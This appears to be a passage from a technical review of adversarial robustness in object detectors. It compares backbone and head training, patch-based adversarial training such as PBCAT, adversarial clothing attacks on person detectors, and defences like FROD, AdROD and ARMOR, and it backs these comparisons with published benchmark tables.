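|---|---|---|---|---|
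| Ordinary | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary | AdamW | full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Adversarial | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial | SGD | a tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Adversarial | SGD | zero (frozen) | 61.9 | 28.8 |
| Adversarial | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial | AdamW | a tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Adversarial | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

Adversarial pre-training adds 13.3 points under attack with SGD at the full learning rate, but only 2.9 with AdamW at the full rate, even though every training image is attacked. A likely reason is that AdamW rescales the update for each weight, so even weights with small gradients move by roughly the learning rate, whereas SGD moves them only slightly. AdamW can therefore move a good backbone's weights far from their pre-trained values.

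Cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth raises the score by 11 points with AdamW but only 2 with SGD. Lower rates also work (31.1 at a twentieth and 30.8 at a hundredth), but the score drops to 28.5 at a fifth of the full rate.

The strongest evidence comes from the frozen backbone, which was trained only to classify ImageNet photographs and whose weights stay fixed during detection training. The detector still reaches 30.0, or 93% of the best score. Most of the robustness that the recipe achieves was evidently in the backbone's features before detection training began.

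Using more compute for detection training doesn't help much. Full PGD training scores about the same as free training but takes ten times the compute. Li and colleagues report "modest gains" from doubling the length of free training, but only clean accuracy rose, by 0.4 points, while the scores under the three attacks fell by about one point each.

### Does noise grow with depth?

Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone matters more because it processes the image first. A perturbation that is tiny in the image can grow as it passes through the layers. A robust backbone keeps it small, whereas a head behind a weak backbone has to learn from badly distorted features.

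The early layers matter more because a perturbation grows as it passes through the network, and once it has grown large enough in the backbone, the features no longer contain what the head needs to find the object. The explanation needs both parts, since growth alone would not make the backbone matter more than the head. If each can amplify a perturbation tenfold, together they amplify it a hundredfold, and stopping the amplification in either one reduces the total to tenfold.

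To test this, Li and colleagues took a ResNet-50 classifier trained on 100 ImageNet classes and split it by depth into two parts with about the same number of weights. They adversarially trained one part and froze the other, then attacked the classifier with 20-step PGD at 4/255:

| Part trained adversarially | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow half | 80.64% | 38.56% |
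| Deep half | 76.22% | 9.88% |

The difference is large, but the two halves have the same number of weights, not the same number of layers. In a ResNet-50, the last nine convolutional layers hold nearly two-thirds of the convolutional weights. An equal split therefore puts about 40 or more of the 49 convolutional layers in the "shallow" half. The experiment compares training most of the layers with training only the last few, so it can't show that early layers matter more than an equal number of late ones.

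It is also only indirect evidence about detectors. Both halves would be part of a detector's backbone, and a detection head does a different job from the last layers of a classifier. It predicts boxes as well as classes, and in Faster R-CNN and FCOS it takes features from several depths of the backbone, not just the end. A more direct test would freeze an ordinary backbone and adversarially train only the head. A score far below the 30.0 that Faster R-CNN reached with a frozen robust backbone would support the explanation. Li and colleagues' ablation doesn't include this test.

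*LipSSD* supports parts of the idea. It made SSD more robust, even without adversarial training, by limiting how much each layer can amplify a perturbation. But it limited the classification branch as well as the backbone, so the result doesn't show where amplification does the most harm.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a defence worked best on the smallest of three versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The two larger versions scored 6 to 13 points lower at recognising attacked images with defects. The paper attributes this to deeper networks amplifying small changes more. However, the small and medium versions both have 12 layers and differ in width, so depth can't explain the gap between them.

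Deeper backbones can even be more robust. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak (2026) studies how natural noise, with no attacker, affects detectors that find objects from text descriptions. Pathak attributes improvements in robustness to the vision backbone rather than the later parts of the detector, and finds that Swin-L, with 24 blocks, is more robust than Swin-T, with 12.

The backbone may also matter more because it is trained on more data. It can learn from more than a million attacked ImageNet images, while the head is trained only on the detection dataset. In the split-classifier experiment, both halves learned from the same images, so the amount of data is probably not the full explanation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adversarially pre-training an entire detector, including its head, on a very large detection dataset. If the head then contributed as much as the backbone,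 its position in the network would matter less than its training data.

### Attacks transfer more easily between heads

Li and colleagues also computed perturbations on one adversarially trained COCO detector and tested them on the others. Two of the targets show the pattern:

| AP50 of the attacked detector | Clean images | Attack computed on itself | On a detector with the same backbone | On the same type of detector with the other backbone |
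|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 36.3 (FCOS) | 41.0 |
| DN-DETR, ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 33.9 (Faster R-CNN), 34.0 (FCOS) | 35.3 |

Perturbations made on one detector do more damage to another when the two share a backbone than when they share a type of head. The gap is nearly five points for Faster R-CNN but less than two for DN-DETR. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) found a similar pattern among six undefended 3D detectors for driving. Its attack, which used printed posters on the road, transferred better between detectors with the same backbone.

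The PGD results of Nazeri and colleagues on undefended detectors suggest the opposite, because changing DETR's backbone didn't weaken the attack but changing the head did. The difference between the two depends heavily on the attack, though. A single-step attack computed on DETR with ResNet-50 had transfer rates of 71.8% to DETR with ResNet-101 and 66.9% to Faster R-CNN. Jayasundara and colleagues also note that attacks computed on convolutional detectors tend to transfer poorly to DETR. The strongest one in their comparison reduced DETR to 6.0 AP, but it needed more than 3,000 iterations.

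The training recipe may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' three ResNet-50 detectors all started from the same robust weights, which changed slowly because the learning rate was low. Their backbones probably still compute very similar features, so a perturbation that damages those features will hurt all three. Detectors whose backbones diverged more during training would have less similar features, even if they had the same architecture.

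If a defence combines several detectors that share a robust backbone, one perturbation may fool them all, so varying the backbones should help more than varying the heads. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work on ensembles mostly varied the heads.

### Moving computation into the backbone

If the backbone matters more, it should get more of a detector's fixed computing time. Li and colleagues added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and repeated its adversarial pre-training. To compensate, they narrowed the heads of Faster R-CNN and FCOS from 256 to 192 channels and cut DN-DETR's encoder from six layers to three.

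| AP50 on COCO, before → after | Clean images | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-weighted attack | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 55.4 → 56.5 | 32.4 → 33.3 | 46.4 → 47.3 | 35.9 → 37.1 | 25.4 → 25.6 |
| FCOS | 53.8 → 55.0 | 31.7 → 33.3 | 50.8 → 52.2 | 30.4 → 31.9 | 24.5 → 25.3 |
| DN-DETR | 52.0 → 53.0 | 32.0 → 32.8 | 47.4 → 47.8 | 30.9 → 31.7 | 20.0 → 20.1 |

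All twelve scores improve, by about one point on average, and none of the detectors becomes slower. Any single gain this small could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why all twelve scores improved.

Clean accuracy improves by about as much as robust accuracy, so the redesign seems to produce slightly better detectors overall, without making them especially robust. Li and colleagues also didn't test the deeper backbone with the original heads, a combination that might have done better still. The cuts to the heads are more informative, because Faster R-CNN became more robust even though its head shrank from 17.7 million weights to 7.3 million.

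### A robust backbone is not enough

In *FROD*, Awais, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) tried to skip adversarial training of the detector. They put an adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50 into RetinaNet and trained the detector on clean VOC images. Under a ten-step classification attack at 8/255, it scored only 0.6, compared with 0.01 with an ordinary backbone, so the detector kept almost none of the backbone's robustness.

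They call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on clean images optimizes only for clean accuracy, so the weight updates can undo what the backbone learned about attacked images. In this first test, training updated three of the backbone's four blocks of layers. When Awais and colleagues varied the number of retrained blocks, robustness fell steadily as it rose, and they recommend retraining one block or none.

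They also changed how the backbone handles the averages that batch normalization records during training. Detection code usually keeps the averages from ImageNet. Updating them on the detection images raised the score under attack from 10.2 to 20.3 and clean accuracy from 64.1 to 67.1. Neither change adds any computation.

A second version, FROD-DAT, trains on clean images for 30 epochs and then on single-step attacks for the last 20. It also adds a penalty,

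$$\mathcal{L}_{imi} = \sum_{l} \big\| f_\theta^{\,l}(x) - f_{\theta'}^{\,l}(x) \big\|_p$$

where $f_\theta^{\,l}$ is the output of block $l$ in the backbone being trained and $f_{\theta'}^{\,l}$ the output of the same block in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty keeps the backbone's features close to the robust ones while still letting its weights change. FROD-DAT scored 25.2 under attack with RetinaNet and 25.0 with Faster R-CNN, at about twice the cost of ordinary training. Once again, changing from a single-stage to a two-stage detector made almost no difference.

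Awais and colleagues report that these scores match or beat MTD and CWAT. But the scores they list for those methods, 22.1 and 22.4, are the same as those Chen and colleagues published for SSD, an older detector with small input images. Awais and colleagues also don't give the step size of their attack, so the absolute scores may be too high. The comparisons between versions of FROD are more reliable because they use the same attack.

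These results fit together with Li and colleagues' once one looks at what happened to the backbone during detection training. In the table below, the RetinaNet results come from *FROD* and the Faster R-CNN results from Li and colleagues:

| Detector, starting from a robust ResNet-50 | Images in detection training | Treatment of the backbone | AP50 on VOC, clean | AP50 on VOC, classification attack |
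|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | clean | three of four blocks retrained | 59.6 | 0.6 |
| RetinaNet | clean | mostly frozen, averages updated | 67.1 | 20.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | attacked | full learning rate, AdamW | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | attacked | frozen | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | attacked | a tenth of the learning rate, AdamW | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The backbone loses its robustness if training changes its weights freely on clean images, and loses much of it if training changes them too fast on attacked images. The two studies used different detectors and attacks, so small differences in the table mean little, but the overall pattern is consistent.

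The table also suggests that training the head on attacked images helps, even if the choice of head matters little. In *FROD*, a Faster R-CNN trained only on clean images, with its backbone mostly frozen, scored 16.9 under attack. Li and colleagues' detector, with a frozen backbone and an adversarially trained head, scored 30.0 under an attack with twice as many steps.

### Does robustness on ImageNet carry over?

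*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, but it studied corruptions such as blur, noise and weather, not attacks. Yamada and Otani trained Mask R-CNN with several backbones on clean COCO images and measured how much AP each version lost on corrupted ones.

Yamada and Otani's most robust ResNet-50 was trained on heavily altered images. On ImageNet, corruption lowered its accuracy by 9.1%, compared with 17.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50. After they trained the whole detector, the losses were 21.8% and 26.5%, so the robust model had lost much of its advantage. Swin-T, a transformer of similar size with no special training for robustness, lost only 18.1%. Yamada and Otani argue that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. When they froze the backbones,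 the specially trained ResNet-50 kept more of its lead. Under noise, for example, it lost 16.4%, while the ordinary one lost 36.1%.

They also tested four adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50s and concluded that adversarial pre-training doesn't help against corruption in detection. But all four detectors lost a smaller share of their AP (20.8% to 24.4%) than the one with an ordinary ResNet-50, and the loss shrank as the pre-training budget grew. However, larger budgets also lowered AP on clean images, so a smaller relative loss doesn't necessarily mean more correct detections.

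These results do not contradict Li and colleagues' findings, because Yamada and Otani never attacked the detectors and fine-tuned them only on clean images. *FROD* also found that robustness disappears under clean fine-tuning.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared eight ResNet-50 backbones under attack. Seven were pre-trained without labels and one with labels, and none was pre-trained adversarially. On ImageNet, attacks lowered accuracy by 46% to 57%, depending on the pre-training. When the backbones were frozen in Faster R-CNN, attacks lowered the score for detecting people by 75% to 85%, and the ranking changed. MoCoV3, the most robust on ImageNet, fell to 18.5 in the detection test, while DINO (a pre-training method unrelated to the detector of the same name) fell only to 22.0.

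Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the task-specific parts of a detector may override the robustness of its backbone. That may be true when the backbones differ only modestly and the head has not been adversarially trained. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the backbones differ much more and the head is trained on attacked images, which probably explains why the backbone's robustness carries over to the detector.

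### Larger robust backbones

Researchers have started to build larger robust vision models, but mostly for purposes other than object detection. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) adversarially trains CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from the start of its pre-training on web-scale data. Chatbots that use the resulting model to process images are also more robust. Earlier attempts only briefly fine-tuned an already trained CLIP on ImageNet. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) introduces the first adversarially trained versions of DINO's vision transformers and uses robust models to judge how similar two images look. In those tests, ConvNeXt networks often did better than vision transformers.

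*Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that DINOv2 is extremely vulnerable to adversarial attacks and proposes a defense that takes less training. The method trains a few extra inputs to the transformer on only 1,600 ImageNet images and leaves the original weights unchanged. A detector could therefore, in principle, use it with a frozen backbone, the setting in which Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN kept most of its robustness.

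Robust pre-training is also used for segmentation, which labels every pixel in an image. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) starts from public robust ImageNet backbones, as Li and colleagues do for detection. Li and colleagues also applied their recipe to a model that separates and labels all the objects and surfaces in an image. Under attack, it scored 20.6 on the standard quality measure, while an earlier robust model scored 15.9 under a weaker attack.

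No study seems to have adversarially trained an object detector built on one of the new robust CLIP or DINO models. The largest adversarially pre-trained backbone in Li and colleagues' detectors, the deepened ConvNeXt-T, has 31 million weights, while the largest undefended detector in the attack studies has about a billion weights.

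## Do the same differences appear against patches and printed textures?

After the same adversarial training, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR were about equally robust to faint changes in every pixel, but their scores differed by tens of points against patches and printed clothes. Faster R-CNN usually did best, though its lead over FCOS nearly disappeared under a stronger attack. Small changes to the training procedure can change one detector's score just as much.

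### From faint noise to a printed shirt

An attacker who changes every pixel by a few levels has to edit the digital image. A patch attack needs only a printer. It covers a small part of the scene but can change that part completely:

$$x' = M \odot T(P) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

Here $P$ is the printed pattern, $T$ places it in the scene at some size and angle, and the mask $M$ is 1 where the pattern is visible and 0 elsewhere. The pattern must work on people and places the attacker has never photographed, so the attacker optimises one pattern over many images while randomly varying its position, rotation and brightness. AdvPatch, the usual baseline, puts a square on each person, with sides 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box, and lowers the highest detection score in each image. Extra terms in the loss keep the pattern smooth and its colours printable.

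A flat patch loses much of its effect when the camera angle changes. To address this, *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdvTexture, a repeating pattern for whole T-shirts, skirts and dresses. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvCaT, which uses a 3D model of a clothed person and allows only patterns that look like camouflage.

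Clothes also cover more of the person than a patch does. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how patch size affects FNC, a defence that limits the size of the feature vectors inside Faster R-CNN. With patches of the usual size, FNC kept AP50 above 53, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. FNC no longer helped against patches 1.5 times as wide that were made specifically for the defended detector.

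### Training on patches and faint noise together

The obvious way to prepare a detector for clothes is to train it on large patches. In *PBCAT*, Li and colleagues found that this made training collapse, and they suspect that large unrestricted patches destroy too much of the object. Their method combines smaller patches with a faint perturbation of the whole image:

1. Give each true box a 50% chance of receiving a patch, and draw the patch's centre at random around the middle of the box. If patches always sat in the same place, the detector could learn to find boxes by looking for patches.
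2. Make the patch a square whose side is a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the box's diagonal, and divide it into 8 by 8 sub-patches.
3. Compute the gradient of the detection loss for every pixel. Keep the 32 sub-patches with the largest average gradient, where a change should do the most damage.
4. Add a strong perturbation $\delta_p$ to these sub-patches and a faint one, $\delta_g$, to the whole image.
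5. Update the detector's weights and both perturbations by free adversarial training, with eight replays per batch.

The full perturbation is

$$\delta = M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g, \qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty \le \beta, \quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty \le 4/255$$

where $M$ now marks the sub-patches that were kept. For Faster R-CNN, $\beta$ is 64/255 and $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{2}/5$, or about 0.28. On a person whose box measures 100 by 240 pixels, the patch is 74 pixels wide. The half that PBCAT keeps has the same area as an AdvPatch square, which would be 52 pixels wide. However, PBCAT changes the pixels under the patch by at most 64 levels, so some of the person remains visible, while a printed patch replaces them entirely.

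Earlier patch training for classifiers tried several patch positions to find the most damaging one, which would be very slow in an image with many objects. PBCAT needs one forward and one backward pass per step, however many objects there are. Compared with training on faint perturbations alone, it increased training time from 34 to 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, from 26 to 38 for FCOS and from 32 to 48 for DN-DETR.

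### Three detectors under four attacks

Li and colleagues trained all three detectors on COCO with an adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50. Their baseline was the detectors that Li, Chen and Hu had trained on global perturbations of 4/255 for the backbone study. AdvPatch, AdvTexture and AdvCaT are designed to hide people from the detector. The AdvPatch images are photographs, while the two texture attacks use a computer-generated person in front of 130 real backgrounds. PGDPatch computes a separate patch, half the area of an AdvPatch square, for each object in the COCO test images. In every case, the attacker optimised the pattern against the detector under test.

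| AP50 | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | PGDPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary training | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 18.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, global perturbations | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| FCOS, ordinary training | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| FCOS, global perturbations | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 | 26.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 | 27.8 |
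| DN-DETR, ordinary training | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| DN-DETR, global perturbations | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.0 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 | 32.7 |

PBCAT gives the best score for every combination of detector and attack. It reduced Faster R-CNN's AP50 on clean photographs of people only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. Li and colleagues don't report clean scores on these images for the other two detectors.

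The PBCAT rows aren't a fair comparison of the three designs. For FCOS and DN-DETR, the training patches could change each pixel by only 32/255, half as much as for Faster R-CNN, and $\lambda$ was 0.2, which halves the area as well. This may be why, compared with training on global perturbations, PBCAT adds 7.1 points to the PGDPatch score of Faster R-CNN but only 1.1 to that of FCOS and 0.7 to that of DN-DETR.

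FCOS and DN-DETR had the same PBCAT settings, so they can be compared. They are nearly tied under AdvPatch, but FCOS leads by 38 points under AdvTexture and DN-DETR leads by 31 under AdvCaT. Because the lead depends on which shirt is used, neither detector is more robust in general.

The rows for global perturbations are comparable across the three detectors because Li, Chen and Hu trained each in nearly the same way. Faster R-CNN does best under all three attacks on people, though it leads FCOS by only 0.4 points under AdvTexture. DN-DETR does worst under those three attacks but best under PGDPatch.

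### Two results that need explaining

Training on global perturbations lowered FCOS's score under AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9. The training may have made FCOS more vulnerable to patches, but AdvPatch may also have worked badly on the ordinary FCOS. The ordinary FCOS isn't robust in general, since both textures reduced its score to almost zero. Researchers could check whether AdvPatch worked badly by testing the patch made for the trained FCOS on the ordinary one. If the score fell well below 53.9, the original attack was too weak.

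The same training did not help DN-DETR against textures, although it helped against both kinds of patch. This may be because the training leaves the transformer's attention vulnerable, which earlier attacks on DETR exploited. But PBCAT raised DN-DETR's AdvCaT score from 0.1 to 56.8 without changing the attention, so the attention design doesn't prevent the detector from learning to resist a texture.

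Ordinary DETR-style detectors seem unusually vulnerable to patches made for them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked each of 11 undefended detectors with patches optimised on that detector. DDETR, presumably Deformable DETR, had the lowest average AP50 for detecting people, at 4.6. SSD scored 16.6, Faster R-CNN 46.4 and YOLOv7 65.1. Scores also varied widely within a family, with the five YOLO versions ranging from 21.7 to 65.1.

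The pattern is less clear when the attacker hasn't optimised the attack against the detector. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 undefended detectors on simulated cars and people with existing attack patterns applied to them. Several YOLO versions held up well, but so did DDQ, a transformer-based detector. Detectors that were more accurate on clean images were not reliably more robust.

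### How much depends on the training recipe

Li and colleagues also varied PBCAT's components, using Faster R-CNN:

| Faster R-CNN, AP50 | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global perturbations only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Solid square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Both, solid square patches | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Both, random half of the sub-patches | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
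| Both, 30% of sub-patches with the largest gradients | 51.3 | 43.7 | 52.6 |
| Both, 50% with the largest gradients (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Both, 70% with the largest gradients | 63.0 | 19.0 | 43.7 |

Training only on solid patches didn't help even against patches, where the detector scored 35.4, slightly below the undefended detector's 37.3. Adding solid patches to global perturbations helped against AdvPatch but hurt against both textures. The large gains on textures appeared only when PBCAT chose the sub-patches by gradient.

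These scores are also very sensitive to the settings. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% lowers the AdvTexture score from 60.2 to 19.0, about the same as the gap between Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR in the PBCAT rows. Li and colleagues tuned these settings on Faster R-CNN, so DN-DETR might do much better with settings of its own. Part of the variation may also be chance, since there are no repeated runs. (The AdvTexture score for the full method is 60.2 in some of the paper's tables and 63.3 in others, without explanation.)

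The backbone's pre-training seems to matter for textures as well. Li and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN with MTD, which also uses global perturbations, but its backbone was not adversarially pre-trained. It scored 54.6 under AdvPatch, close to the 56.1 of the detector with an adversarially pre-trained backbone. Under AdvTexture, it scored only 1.4, while the other detector scored 30.5. The two detectors were also trained with different attacks, but that choice had made little difference against faint perturbations.

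Patches made for one PBCAT detector are usually less harmful to another. Faster R-CNN scored 80.7 against patches made for FCOS and 83.1 against those made for DN-DETR, compared with 77.6 against its own. FCOS fell to 58.0 against its own patch but stayed near 80 against the other two. DN-DETR scored 56.3 against its own patch and 59.9 against the one made for FCOS. (The paper's table is ambiguous about which detector is the target, but only this reading fits its conclusion that transferred patches do less damage.)

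### Clothes made for the trained detector

Zhang and colleagues tested Li, Chen and Hu's adversarially trained detectors against Texture3D. It uses the same kind of 3D model as AdvCaT, but the attacker can set every pixel of the clothing freely because the texture doesn't have to look like camouflage. With a texture made for each trained detector, Faster R-CNN scored 6.0 and FCOS 5.2, whereas the gap between them under AdvCaT was almost 22 points. The two-stage detector's apparent advantage may therefore depend on how much freedom the attacker has, although the tests also used different image sizes.

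Zhang and colleagues then printed the textures, made shirts and trousers from them, and filmed two people turning in a circle. They counted an attack as successful if the detector drew no confident, well-placed box around the person:

| Share of images in which the clothes hid the wearer | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the trained detector | Clothes made for several detectors at once |
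|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary training | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, global perturbations | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |

Adversarial training on faint perturbations gives a detector excellent protection against clothes designed for a different detector, but very little against clothes designed for the trained detector itself. The clothes in the last column are the most worrying for a defender because they worked against all nine defences in the study. Zhang and colleagues optimised them jointly against the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and one with FNC.

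Zhang and colleagues didn't test PBCAT. Li and colleagues ran their Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes and report that it detected the wearer in most frames. But the creators of those attacks supplied the videos, so nobody had designed the clothes to defeat PBCAT. Texture3D would be a much harder test. It would also be fairly easy to run, because the trained detector and the attack code are both public.

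Clothing-based attacks have also improved since then. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds camouflage from small adjustable tiles and reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. There seem to be no results available for PBCAT against these newer clothes.

### Repeated rounds of attack and training on YOLOv10

A defender who trains on existing patches should expect the attacker to make new ones. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, from January 2026, simulated this contest with YOLOv10b, a mid-sized version of YOLOv10. In each round, the attacker optimised patches against the current detector, and the defender trained a detector on images with those patches. The study varied whether the attacker added one or three patches per round, and whether the defender trained on only the newest patches or on all patches so far.

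Training with one new patch per round and no old ones worked poorly. Plain grey patches, which only hide part of the person, lowered AP from about 58 to 52. Optimised patches that the detector had not trained on lowered it by another 10 points on average and 16 at worst. With three new patches per round, the detector resisted patches from the latest round better but did worse on those from the round before. Keeping all the old patches in the training set fixed this. Later detectors were then more robust on average, but new patches still lowered their accuracy more than grey patches did.

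The YOLOv10 study's conclusion that adversarial training alone isn't enough applies mainly to training on a small, fixed set of patches. PBCAT updates its patches at every training step, so the detector can't just memorise a few patterns. This would have been difficult in the YOLOv10 study, where each physical-style patch took about three and a half hours to optimise. The study also used no adversarially pre-trained backbone. The paper itself advises caution because the patches came from a different dataset than the training images and differed in size between training and testing.

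### Patches unlike those in training

*AdROD*, from August 2026, includes a direct test of what happens when the patches change. Its baseline is YOLO-small, adversarially trained on stop signs with patches. The test patches were made for the undefended detector, so this is a relatively easy test of the trained one. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, labels it wrongly or places its box badly:

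| Attack success rate, YOLO-small | No defence | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs (four attacks) | 38–85% | 9–19% | 15–22% |
| People (two attacks) | 59–69% | 65–68% | 9–17% |
| Traffic lights (two attacks) | 44–73% | 23–48% | 10–20% |
| Cars (two attacks) | 87–91% | 50–61% | 25–29% |

Adversarial training on stop signs works well on stop signs, helps somewhat on traffic lights and cars, and does not help on people. Under one of the two attacks on people, the trained detector did worse than the undefended one. The type of pattern also matters. Against a semi-transparent overlay covering the whole stop sign, a detector trained on patches placed on people did noticeably worse than the one trained on stop signs.

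AdROD uses no attacks in training. For each video frame, it generates ten slightly different versions of the detector from random noise. Each version receives the image with its pixels shuffled differently within small blocks, so a patch that fools one version may not fool the others. This takes about 13 times as long as running the detector once, though a second mode that switches on only when a tracked object suddenly disappears takes much less computation. AdROD also worked on Faster R-CNN, where it cut the success rate of a printed stop-sign patch from 64% to 9%. That test didn't include an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training generalizes to new patches any better in a two-stage detector than in YOLO.

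PBCAT partly avoids the problem by training on all 80 COCO classes and adding perturbations outside the patches. Training on a wider range of patches also helped some defences in Zheng and colleagues' study. SAC, which finds patches and removes them before detection, scored only 4.2 against one unfamiliar attack, but 71.3 after retraining on a large collection of other patches. Ad-YOLO, which adds "patch" as a detection class, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 against the same attack.

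In *ARMOR*, also from August, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) used YOLOv3 with only 780 training images of cars seen from above. Adversarial fine-tuning was "highly unstable" and gave bad results in every setting, so they left it out of their tables and gave no figures for how it handled new patches. The instability fits Li, Chen and Hu's argument that adversarial training needs a lot of data.

ARMOR trains on squares of random pixels placed in the middle of each car instead of optimised patches. Its second training phase also blacks out everything outside the true boxes, and its third mixes these images with normal ones. Under patches made specifically to defeat it, its average confidence on real cars was 0.62, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the other defences. The strongest of several modified attacks lowered this to 0.48. Blacking out the background contributed more than the random patches,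 which raised confidence from 0.14 to 0.25. Training on blacked-out images then raised it to 0.59 but initially produced many false detections, which the third phase removed.

With a printed patch fixed to a car's roof, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.75, while a YOLOv3 with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.38. The attacker had made the patch for the original undefended detector. Wang and colleagues also tried ARMOR on YOLOv11n, a much smaller model, using a patch made for YOLOv3. Its average confidence was 0.68, compared with 0.55 after ordinary fine-tuning.
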